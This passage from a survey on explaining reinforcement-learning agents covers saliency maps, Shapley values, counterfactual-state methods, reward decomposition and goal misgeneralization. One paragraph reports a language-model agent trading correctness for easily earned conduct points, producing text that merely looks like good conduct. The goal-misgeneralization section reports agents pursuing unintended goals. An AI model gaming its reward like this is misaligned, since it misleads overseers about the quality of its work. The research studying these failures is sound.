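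One of the three exceptions was a claim that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised its route. The researchers placed an extra pellet beside a path from training, and the agent ignored it. This supports the claim much better than a saliency map alone, because a player with a more general strategy would respond to the extra pellet.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish this kind of intervention from blurring, which changes the pixels but not the game. The game would also never produce a blurred frame, so the network's response to one may mean little. To change the game itself, they used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. They tested three claims suggested by saliency maps, using agents trained on Breakout and on Amidar, which is similar to Pac-Man.

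**Tunnels in Breakout.** Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it. The tunnel is highly salient, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the tunnel should stay salient when the whole wall moves sideways. But its saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and mirroring the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. So the claim fails as a general statement about tunnels. The agent might still aim at tunnels in the usual place, since this experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

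In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tried fixing the score, counting it down from 3,000, resetting it to zero every few steps and replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For one type of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these four correlations as statistically insignificant, although their table lists three as significant; all four are weak. The drop in reward confirms that the score affects the agent's behaviour, as the map suggested, but the map could not show how the agent used the score or predict which changes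 would reduce its reward most.

Nearby enemies in the game Amidar looked more salient, as expected if the agent had learned to watch for danger. In 1,000 recorded frames, saliency maps made by masking whole objects showed no consistent relationship between saliency and distance. Maps made by blurring showed a weak relationship for all five enemies, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies by hand, the relationship was statistically significant for only one of the five. Most of the apparent effect of distance may therefore have come from other things that varied with it during play.

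Saliency maps did well in the hint experiment because the question was whether certain pixels affected the output, which blurring tests directly. The claims about tunnels, scores and enemies were about what the pixels meant to the agent. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by experiment. Their experiments cover only two games and one network design, so they show that such claims can fail but not how often.

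### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that provide the same information, just as the but-for test misses Suzy's throw. If a road sign and a map both show the taxi which way to turn, hiding only one of them doesn't change its decision. Using Shapley values, a method from game theory, addresses this by hiding features in every possible combination.

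Let v(C) be the result when only the features in the set C are known. Imagine revealing the features one by one in some order, and record how much the result changes when feature i appears. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(C with i added) − v(C)], where C is the set of features revealed before i

For example, suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament of 100. Any two can pass a law and none can alone, so each party's Shapley value is ⅓. Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the result when all features are known and the result when none are. Features that always make the same contribution must get equal credit, and a feature that never changes the result must get none. Finally, if two games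 are added together, a feature's credit in the combined game must be the sum of its credits in the two games.

In RL, the credit each feature gets depends on what v measures. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. The first sign says "right, 10 miles" and the second "left, 2 miles". Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination equally quickly, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip. Each move gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives a reward of 10. The table shows how each quantity v could measure changes when the car goes from knowing neither feature of the sign to knowing both, and how much credit each feature gets.

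| Quantity explained | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.5 → 1, credit 0.25 each | 0.5 → 1, credit 0.25 each |
| Return the car actually earns | 8 → 8, credit 0 each | 4 → 9, credit 2.5 each |
| Return an observer predicts | 8.5 → 8, credit −0.25 each | 8.5 → 9, credit 0.25 each |

The first sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect how well the car does. It gets negative credit for the prediction because an observer who sees it can infer that the car still has a long way to go, not because reading it harms the car.

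Some earlier researchers applied Shapley values to an agent's value function. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) showed that the resulting values do not explain the agent's performance. For example, an agent that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is always zero and no square gets any credit for the prediction. But if the opponent has two marks in a line, the agent has to see them to block the third square. When Beechey and colleagues measured how hiding squares would change the agent's play, and therefore its return, those two marks got the most credit.

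A feature's effect on performance can be measured by hiding features in one state only or in every state. Hiding them in every state gives the feature's overall importance. A feature can also receive negative credit for performance. In a simulated taxi task, knowing the destination before collecting the passenger made the agent do worse on average. If it knew the destination but not where the passenger was, it was more likely to drive straight to the destination.

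The road-sign example also raises a causal problem, because the distance gets half the credit for each turn even though the car follows only the arrows. This happens because Beechey and colleagues fill in a hidden feature by averaging over the states that the car visits. Since "10 miles" always appears with "right", the distance reveals the arrow. But if someone repainted the distance and left the arrow alone, the car would turn the same way. Like the taxi's logbook, these credits reflect what tends to occur together, and they could differ from the result of an intervention.

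The alternative is to fill in hidden features independently of the known ones. Direction then gets all the credit for the turn, and any feature that the policy ignores gets none. But this requires running the policy on combinations such as "right, 2 miles", which the car never meets. Beechey and colleagues consider the results of such tests uninterpretable, and add that neural networks usually use every input at least a little. The independent version seems better suited to finding causes, provided that the policy behaves sensibly on the unusual combinations.

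Either version takes a lot of computation, because n features have 2ⁿ possible combinations. A 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper has 16 squares and therefore 65,536 combinations for each state, which Beechey and colleagues consider close to the limit for exact calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a sample of the combinations instead.

### Generating a state in which the agent acts differently

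A user who knows that the ice mattered may still want to know how much more ice it would have taken to change the taxi's choice. The user can learn this from a counterfactual state, which is a similar situation in which the agent would take a different action. Gajcin and Dusparic describe two methods that use neural networks to generate such states.

Olson and colleagues' method splits the policy network just before its last layer. The earlier layers turn a game image into a compressed code, and the last layer turns the code into action probabilities. The method searches for a nearby code that leads to the desired action, then uses a separate network to turn the result back into an image. Many codes correspond to no realistic image, so it searches in an even more compressed space to make realistic results more likely. The method requires access to the policy network's internals.

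GANterfactual-RL, by Huber and colleagues, needs only a record of states and the action the agent chose in each. It groups the states by action and treats the task as translation between groups. A generator network alters a state so that it looks as if it belongs to the group for the desired action. A discriminator network learns to tell real states from generated ones, which pushes the generator toward realistic results.

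Both methods look for states with similar features, but one such state can be hard or impossible to reach from another. In a chess example from Gajcin and Dusparic, a user asks when moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. A method designed for classifiers returned a position that looked much like the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other, so a player could not use it as advice.

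The position might still reveal something about causes. If the program would play the move there, then the differences between the two positions jointly account for its choosing a different move. The but-for test doesn't require the alternative to be reachable. Reachability matters when asking what would have to happen from here for the agent to choose differently. Psychologists call the answer to that question a prefactual, such as "if you earn more in future, the bank will approve your loan", as opposed to "if you had earned more, it would have approved your loan".

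### RACCER: reachable and certain states

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, propose a method for generating prefactuals. It starts from the current state x and searches for a sequence of actions A leading to a state in which the agent would choose the desired action a′. It scores each sequence on three measures, and lower is better for all of them:

- Reachability, R = the number of actions in A
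- Fidelity, F = 1 − the product of the probabilities that the agent would choose each action in A, which the method calculates from its Q-values
- Stochastic certainty, S = 1 − the probability that the agent chooses a′ after the sequence

The total is L = αR + βF + γS, where α, β and γ are weights. R is first rescaled to between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose that all the weights are 1 and that rescaling divides the number of actions by 20. One sequence has three actions, which the agent would choose with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and it leads to the desired action 80% of the time. Its total is 0.15 + 0.64 + 0.20 = 0.99. Another has six actions, each with probability 0.95, and leads to the desired action 90% of the time. Its total is 0.30 + 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.66. RACCER selects the longer sequence, which has the lower total because the agent is much more likely to follow it.

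The method builds a tree of possible futures from the current state, searching promising branches more. It returns the state with the lowest total among those in which the agent would choose a′. It runs each sequence several times to estimate certainty, since chance events may affect the outcome.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid games. In GridWorld, the agent has to shoot a dragon while trees and walls regrow in its way. In Frozen Lake, it has to cross ice where its moves sometimes fail.

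| Average result | RACCER: GridWorld | RACCER: Frozen Lake | GANterfactual-RL: GridWorld | GANterfactual-RL: Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a state | 75% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent chose a′ there | 100% | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| Reachability | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Fidelity | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stochastic certainty | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

RACCER's advantage is partly built in. It discards any state in which the agent would not choose a′, so its 100% is guaranteed. Any GANterfactual-RL state that did not appear in a search tree 20 actions deep automatically received the worst score, 1, on the last three measures, so the scores near 1 mainly show that the search rarely found those states. GANterfactual-RL's failures in the second row are more informative, because a state in which the agent does not choose a′ cannot explain why it did not choose a′ originally.

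RACCER often produced no state because a well-trained agent would never take the desired action. This accounted for 80 of its 123 failures in GridWorld and 72 of 77 in Frozen Lake. Its fidelity score of 0.79 in GridWorld means the agent would typically have only about a one-in-five chance of following the suggested path.

In a user study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for GANterfactual-RL. They were no better at choosing between a cautious agent and a fast one. This fits what the method shows, since users can learn little about how an agent weighs cost against speed from a set of states in which it would shoot.

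### A larger test with shared bicycles

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests these methods on a more realistic task. The agent moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing system. Its state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station.

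One study compared GANterfactual-RL with the original RACCER and two faster versions that use an evolutionary algorithm. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for different past actions that would have led to a different one, so it tests the agent's history as well as its current state.

| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Features changed |
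|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL needed more than half a day of training before it could explain anything. Some of the states it generated broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The RACCER methods avoid this by using only states that the simulator can produce. All four methods found an explanation for 99 of the 100 decisions tested, but the task was easier than in the grid games because any change of action counted as a success.

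Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users. Even the original RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. An operator who asks why the agent sent five bikes to one station would get a state in which about a dozen features differ, some of which may have had no effect on the decision. Finding out which ones mattered would take further tests that change the features separately and in combination. The researchers have already modified the simulator to start from a chosen state, which would make such tests possible.

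## Objectives and the trade-offs between them

Two taxis with identical sensor readings at the same junction can take different roads because one gives more weight to safety. State features alone would not explain the difference. Gajcin and Dusparic group together three methods that explain such differences by contrasting objectives. Reward decomposition splits the value of each action into parts, trade-off explanations compare the chosen plan with alternatives, and policy comparison compares agents trained with different priorities. All three support claims such as "it preferred speed to safety", but the meaning of these claims is less clear than it seems.

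### What "it preferred speed to safety" asserts

The taxi's choice switches from the short road to the long one when its safety weight, w, rises above 0.75. If w is 0.5, the taxi takes the short road, and an observer can infer from this only that w is below 0.75.

The threshold also depends on the roads:

threshold = extra minutes on the long road ÷ extra expected crash loss on the short road = 6 ÷ 8

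If the crash risk were 1% instead of 2%, the expected loss would be 4 minutes and the threshold 1.5. A taxi with a weight of 1.4 would then take the short road, even though it gives a minute of crash loss more weight than a minute of travel. The weight of 0.5 also means little without the value assigned to a crash. If the designer had valued a crash at 200 minutes instead of 400 and set the weight to 1, every score would be the same.

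A more precise claim is that, given these roads, the taxi would have taken the long road if its safety weight had been above 0.75. If the taxi uses the weight when choosing a road, a researcher can test this by changing the weight at the junction. Otherwise, the researcher has to retrain the taxi with a different weight. A network that takes the weight as an input might switch to the long road at 0.68, in which case 0.75 is the threshold in the designer's scores but not in the taxi's behaviour.

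*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) studied agents that take preference weights as an input. One agent controls a simulated running robot and trades speed against energy use. When the weight on speed rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and the weight on saving energy fell by the same amount, the agent's total reward for speed rose from 1,033 to 2,442 and its total reward for saving energy fell from 2,417 to 1,741. The weights affect how this agent runs, but totals over whole runs don't show which individual movements would have been different with other weights.

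### Splitting a Q-value into components

Most agents balance more than two things, over many steps. Ordinary training adds all the rewards into one number, so the Q-values are totals too. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing agent that swerves. It may be getting closer to the goal or avoiding an obstacle, and the total can't distinguish the two. Their solution is to keep the types of reward separate during training. If the reward is a sum of components, the Q-value is as well:

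Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Each Q꜀ is the future reward of type c that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its usual policy. To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to a₂, the method subtracts one set of components from the other:

Δ꜀ = Q꜀(s, a₁) − Q꜀(s, a₂)

A positive difference is an advantage of a₁ and a negative one is a disadvantage. Suppose the taxi's designer adds four components to the original two and keeps the safety weight at 0.5.

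| Component | Short road | Long road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −4 | −10 | +6 |
| Tolls | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Fuel | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Safety, weighted | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Comfort | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Tyre wear | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | −13 | −15 | +2 |

Six reasons are a lot for a passenger, and some agents have more. The reward function for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had over ten components. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which they calculate as follows:

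1. Add up the disadvantages. Here d = 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d. Time alone gives 6, which is too little, but time and tolls give 9.
3. Add up that set without its smallest member. Here v = 9 − 3 = 6.
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum is greater than v. Safety and comfort give 7.

The explanation is that the time and tolls saved by taking the short road outweigh the loss of safety and comfort. The tolls have to be on the list because the time saved would not be enough by itself, as step 4 shows. Fuel and tyre wear are left out. If the chosen action has no disadvantages, both lists are empty.

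The calculation is close to a but-for test. Deleting a component from both scores intervenes on the reward, which *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) includes among the variables of a structural causal model. Deleting time or tolls would send the taxi down the long road, but deleting fuel would not. Deleting an advantage that the list omits can never change the choice, because the listed advantages already outweigh every disadvantage.

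But a listed advantage isn't always decisive. If time and tolls were each worth +6 and the only disadvantage were safety at −4, the list would contain only one of these advantages, chosen by a fixed ordering. Deleting it would not change the choice, because the other would still outweigh safety. The unlisted advantage is a backup cause, like Billy's rock, and a passenger who hears only "because it was faster" would not know about it.

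### Predicting the effect of different weights

Because each component has its own value, the values are easy to add up again with different weights. In the table, the four new components cancel out, so the taxi's choice still changes at a safety weight of 0.75. Component values therefore seem to offer a quick way to find out what a more cautious agent would do.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the components describe only what to expect under the existing policy. Suppose the taxi could also drive slowly over the ice, taking 7.5 minutes and cutting the expected crash loss to 2. At a weight of 0.5, driving slowly scores −8.5 and driving at normal speed scores −8, so the taxi drives at normal speed. At a weight of 1, the old components give −12 for the short road, which implies that the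 taxi will take the long one, at −10. But a taxi retrained with that weight would take the short road slowly, for −9.5. The prediction fails because the old components assume the taxi drives the short road at normal speed, while the higher weight makes driving it slowly the better choice.

### Wrong forecasts that cause the action

Component values are estimates, and Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an existing training method called HRA gets them systematically wrong. HRA trains each component as if the agent will pursue only that component from then on. When they tested it in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs, the agent stayed directly below a treasure, walking into a wall until the episode ended.

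The components showed why the agent walked into the wall instead of moving up. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode. After any other move, the treasure component still predicted that the agent would collect the treasure, and the gold component predicted that it would also collect some gold. Together, these predictions made walking into the wall look better, but in practice the agent collected neither.

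Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that explanations based on HRA can mislead. They would mislead someone who wanted to know what the agent was about to do, but they accurately explained why it hit the wall, because the agent chose its move by adding up these mistaken numbers.

Their own training method updates every component on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that, for an agent that stores its values in a table, the components converge to the correct values for the best policy. In Cliffworld, where they could calculate the true values, the error fell to nearly zero. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) nevertheless used HRA, and checked that agents trained with it learned about as well as agents trained without decomposition. This check can't show that the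 components are correct because, as Juozapaitis and colleagues note, components can be wrong even when the agent performs well.

Errors can also occur with sounder methods. In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft, the crash component can only be zero or negative. MacGlashan and colleagues found that its estimated value tended to oscillate around zero once the agent had learned to land. Such errors can be hard to detect from behaviour because the agent acts on the total. If the taxi estimated +8 for time and −6 for safety, the margin would still be 2 and it would make the same turn.

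### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) explains a whole plan by showing what the agent gave up. Its example is a robot that crosses a building while minimising a weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusion into private areas. Once the robot has a route, the method looks for an alternative route for each objective that does better on that objective. The alternative must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route is better on one objective without being worse on another.

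The method then fills in a template to explain, for example, that the robot could arrive 5 minutes sooner by another route, but decided that the time saved was not worth an increase of 0.4 in the expected number of collisions. If no other route would improve a given objective, the robot reports that it has already achieved the best possible value for that objective. The designer also has to choose how large an improvement to look for, because the user learns little from an alternative almost identical to the chosen route.

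Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations on 99 people. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best one at those prices. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. Participants did worst when the robot had planned with different priorities from theirs. In those cases, the fitted model implies that a typical participant would be right about 44% of the time without explanations and 75% with them. This is good evidence that the explanations help people notice when an agent's priorities differ from their own.

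The template needs more care as a causal account because "I decided not to do that" suggests that the robot considered the faster route, but the method finds that route afterwards by solving a separate planning problem. The robot's weights guarantee only that the alternative has a higher total cost, so a planner that minimises this cost would not have chosen it.

The robot would not necessarily switch to the alternative if it gave more weight to the objective in question, though a user might also assume that it would. For example, suppose the taxi has a middle road that takes 8 minutes and has an expected crash loss of 4. No other road beats it on both time and safety, so it is Pareto-optimal, and the method could offer it as the safer alternative to the short road.

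| Safety weight | Short: −4 − 8w | Middle: −8 − 4w | Long: −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −8 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.75 | −10 | −11 | −10 |
| 1 | −12 | −12 | −10 |

No safety weight makes the middle road the best choice, because it beats the short road only at weights above 1 and the long road only at weights below 0.5. As the weight rises, the taxi switches directly from the short road to the long one. The comparison with the middle road accurately describes a trade-off between 4 minutes and 4 units of crash loss, but a researcher has to vary the weight to find out how it affects the taxi's choice. *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* does this, using clustering and decision trees to summarise how different weights lead to different plans.

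### Comparing agents trained with different priorities

For an agent with a fixed network, varying the weight means training more agents. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) did this in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* with a simulated car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving at a steady speed. The simulated car can slow down and merge behind the other car, or speed up and merge in front. They trained a cautious policy whose reward function gave no weight to progress along the road, and others with progress weights from 1 to 4 and the remaining weights unchanged. The cautious policy and the policy with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, while those with weights of 2, 3 and 4 merged in front, so the threshold for these policies lies between 1 and 2.

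It is harder to say which individual actions the weight explains. Even two policies trained in the same way, with the same weights, disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times in 1,000 episodes. A different action is therefore not enough to establish a different preference. Gajcin and colleagues attribute a disagreement to preference only if it meets three conditions:

- Both policies strongly favour their own action.
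- They value the current state about equally.
- After each has followed its own course for up to ten steps, they value their respective outcomes about equally.

If one policy ends up with a much less satisfactory outcome than the other, the more likely explanation is that it drives badly. The filter removed every disagreement between policies trained in the same way and every disagreement with a barely trained policy. The table shows the disagreements that remained between the cautious policy and the others.

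| Progress weight | Disagreements with the cautious policy | Attributed to preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

These results fit the way the cars merged, though the researchers chose the cut-offs for the three conditions by hand. The explanations are less helpful. They list how the features differ between the two sets of outcomes, for example that one policy "prefers" states with lower speed and a larger steering angle. Lower speed results from the car's caution, and a user still has to work out which objective led to it.

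Rajapakse and colleagues describe research on explaining multi-objective agents as scarce. They look for the behaviours that produce a trade-off within one agent. They record the agent under a given weighting of its objectives and sort short stretches of its movement into clusters. They then train one copy of the agent on all the recordings, and further copies with one cluster left out of each. When speed and energy had equal weights, leaving out a cluster of small, slow hops raised a running robot's speed reward by 34% and lowered its energy reward by 15%. This suggests that the hops saved energy but reduced speed.

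However, this evidence is about the copies, not the original agent, and even the copy trained on all the recordings earned about 10% less reward for speed than the original. When speed had three times the weight of energy, leaving out any one cluster changed each reward by less than 5%, so the method found no behaviour that mattered much to the trade-off at that setting.

### Rewards that don't divide into objectives

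Reward decomposition needs a reward that is a sum of meaningful parts. If a taxi earns 10 points only when it arrives both on time and undamaged, its reward can't be divided this way, because punctuality and safety earn nothing separately.

Even when a reward divides neatly, some parts may not be things anyone wants for their own sake. Designers often add shaping rewards, small rewards that guide an agent toward the real objective during training. In Lunar Lander, these include rewards for getting closer to the landing pad and penalties for high speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the crash penalty to matter most in a decision near the pad, but the minimal explanation consisted mainly of speed and distance to the pad. Other decisions were similar. MacGlashan and colleagues, using a different training method, also found that shaping rewards kept a large influence throughout training.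 It is then more accurate to say that the agent fired the engine to reduce its speed than to say that it did so to avoid a crash, even though the designer cared about speed only because of crashes.

A reward component can also measure less than its name suggests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language-model agent whose reward added points for a correct answer to points for good conduct, such as avoiding redundant steps. The reward function received only the agent's text and the right answer, so it had to calculate the conduct points from the text. Conduct points were often easier to earn than correctness points, so the agent could trade correctness for conduct points. Breaking the reward down by component could reveal that trade, but a high conduct score might mean only that the agent had learned to produce text that looked like good conduct.

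### When the policy doesn't consult its values

If the taxi's policy network outputs "short" without calculating Q-values, the table of six components may correctly describe the two roads, and even why training favoured the short one, but it does not describe anything that happened at the junction.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent of this type, which controls the pumps for four connected water tanks. A language model rewrites the code of the reward function to return each component separately. TalkToAgent then simulates what will happen after the agent's action and adds up the future rewards for each component. In one case, the researchers concluded that the agent had first concentrated on the water level in tank 2 and later on both of the tanks it had to regulate. But the reward function gives errors in the two tanks equal weight, so the order may reflect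 how water moves through the tanks rather than a preference for tank 2. The simulation shows the consequences of the agent's action, which the agent may never have represented.

MacGlashan and colleagues connect the components to the policy more closely. In their version of actor-critic training, the critic estimates a separate value for each component, and the actor learns from the weighted sum. They measure a component's influence by removing it from the sum and checking how much the direction in which the critic would push the action changes. A component can have a large value but little influence if the agent will receive about the same amount whatever it does. The queue at the bridge, which delayed the taxi equally on both roads, is an example. This method measures a cause in training, since the critic's push changes the policy's later choices and not the current one. They add that the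 link between values and choices is weaker in methods that train the policy directly on the rewards it received.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested one of these diagnoses. A simulated two-legged robot learning to cross rough ground tended to stand still early in training. The penalty for falling had far more influence at that stage than the reward for moving forward, which suggested that the penalty was discouraging the robot from trying to walk. The researchers started the weight on falling at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1 during training. Over ten training runs, these robots moved forward significantly more early on than robots trained with a constant weight.

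## Goals and stated reasons: whether they are at work in the agent

A goal is easiest to test in a goal-conditioned agent, which receives the goal as an input alongside the state. When such an agent has chosen action a while pursuing goal G, Gajcin and Dusparic phrase the user's question as a search for another goal for which it would have chosen a′.

Suppose a shared taxi carrying Ana turns left at a junction, and the explanation given is that it was going to collect another passenger, Ben. Going straight on would have got Ana home in 5 minutes, whereas the route past Ben takes 12. To test the explanation, a researcher puts the taxi back at the junction, changes its goal from "collect Ben" to "deliver Ana" and reruns the policy. If the taxi then goes straight on, the goal made the difference.

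Now suppose a lorry is blocking the road ahead. The taxi turns left under either goal, so "I turned left to collect Ben" fails the but-for test. The lorry fails it too, because without it the taxi would still have turned left to collect Ben. As with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, a researcher who changed only one thing at a time would find no cause.

Ana is asking about a route, so the test has to cover the whole trip. In a hierarchical agent, a high-level policy periodically picks a subgoal and a low-level policy steers toward it. If the researcher changes the subgoal only at the junction, the high-level policy may soon set it back to "collect Ben", and the taxi will turn round. Holding the new subgoal fixed for the rest of the trip avoids this. But this doesn't show why the high-level policy chose to collect Ben, which may be what Ana wants to know if she suspects the taxi of running up her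 fare. To test that, the researcher would have to change what the high-level policy responds to, for instance by cancelling Ben's request.

These tests can show that the goal input affects the route, but not that the input's label is accurate. If Ben always waited outside the station during training, the agent may have learned to drive to the station whenever the input is "collect Ben", and this would go unnoticed until Ben waited somewhere else.

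### Goals acquired in training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced this kind of failure in video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in new conditions the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the intended goal. They also found it in three other tasks.

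| Task | During training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

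In Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

A developer who watched the CoinRun agent during training would probably have explained its run to the right by its reward function: it was going for the coin, because coins earn reward. The training levels can't support this explanation. Let G_coin be the agent's return under the real reward function, and G_end its return under one that pays 10 for reaching the right-hand end. If no agent can reach the end without touching the coin, then on every training level, and for every policy π,

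G_coin(π) = G_end(π)

Training responds only to rewards, so with the same random draws, replacing "coin" with "right-hand end" in the designer's reward function would have produced the same network. The part of the explanation that mentions coins therefore fails the but-for test. The reward still helped cause the behaviour, since an agent that never earned any would not have learned to run right.

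The goal an agent acquires depends on what its network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour stand-ins that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often, as keys do. More varied training helps. The agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. But in the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

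*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that training on randomly varied levels still produced goal misgeneralization in small grid worlds. Methods that focus on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result were more robust. If misplaced coins are rare, an agent that ignores them loses little on average, but it does very badly on the levels that have them.

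Value estimates can be as misleading about an agent's goal as the reward function. Langosco and colleagues used actor-critic training, so they could compare the critic's value estimates with the agent's behavior. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have led to the mistaken conclusion that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

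Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to decide from behaviour whether an agent has a goal. They compare the hypothesis that a recorded path came from an agent pursuing some reward function R to the hypothesis that it came from a "device", a policy d with no goal.

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) × P(R), summed over reward functions

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | d) × P(d), summed over policies

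By this definition, a path shows goal misgeneralization if it is more probable under the agent hypothesis and the agent earns little reward in the new environment. In a test on a small grid, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorised a single route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also uses only behaviour, so it can find the goal that best predicts what the agent does, but it can't show that anything in the network represents that goal.

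### Explaining a learned reward function

In CoinRun, the designers at least knew the reward function. Many systems learn one from human demonstrations or judgements and store it in a neural network, so nobody can read directly what it rewards. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains such a function by showing the user pairs of short trajectories that start in the same state but differ in how the agent acts, along with the average reward the function gives each one. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4 and a car that swerves gets +2, so the user might guess that the function penalises swerving.

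The method scores possible pairs on six criteria. It prefers pairs in which:

- the rewards differ a lot
- the trajectories are otherwise similar
- the comparison differs from those already shown
- the agent's choice matters in the starting state
- an agent trained on this reward function might plausibly take the alternative
- both trajectories are short.

Wehner and colleagues tried two ways of finding good pairs. One adapts the tree search that game-playing programs use. The other makes the agent depart from its recorded path for a few steps and then follow its policy, which takes about a third of the time.

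They tested both in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and reduces the fire. In place of human users, they trained a second neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-chosen features, and measured how well it predicted the rewards of new trajectories. Pairs from the tree search worked best, and randomly generated pairs were far worse. The correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, or about 36% of the variation, possibly because the learned function was noisy and often gave different rewards to situations that looked alike. People might do better or worse, since they can't use all 46 features at once as a network can.

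These pairs explain why the reward function gave a particular score, but not why the agent acted as it did. "Had the car swerved, the function would have given it 2" can be true whatever the car was trying to do. The trajectories from the tree search also averaged fewer than three steps, so they mainly show what the function rewards immediately, while an agent learns to pursue reward over a whole episode. A developer could use the pairs to find that a reward function penalises the wrong thing. But an agent trained on that function may have acquired some other goal that happened to earn reward, as in CoinRun, so the developer would still have to test the agent.

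### Moving a target inside a network

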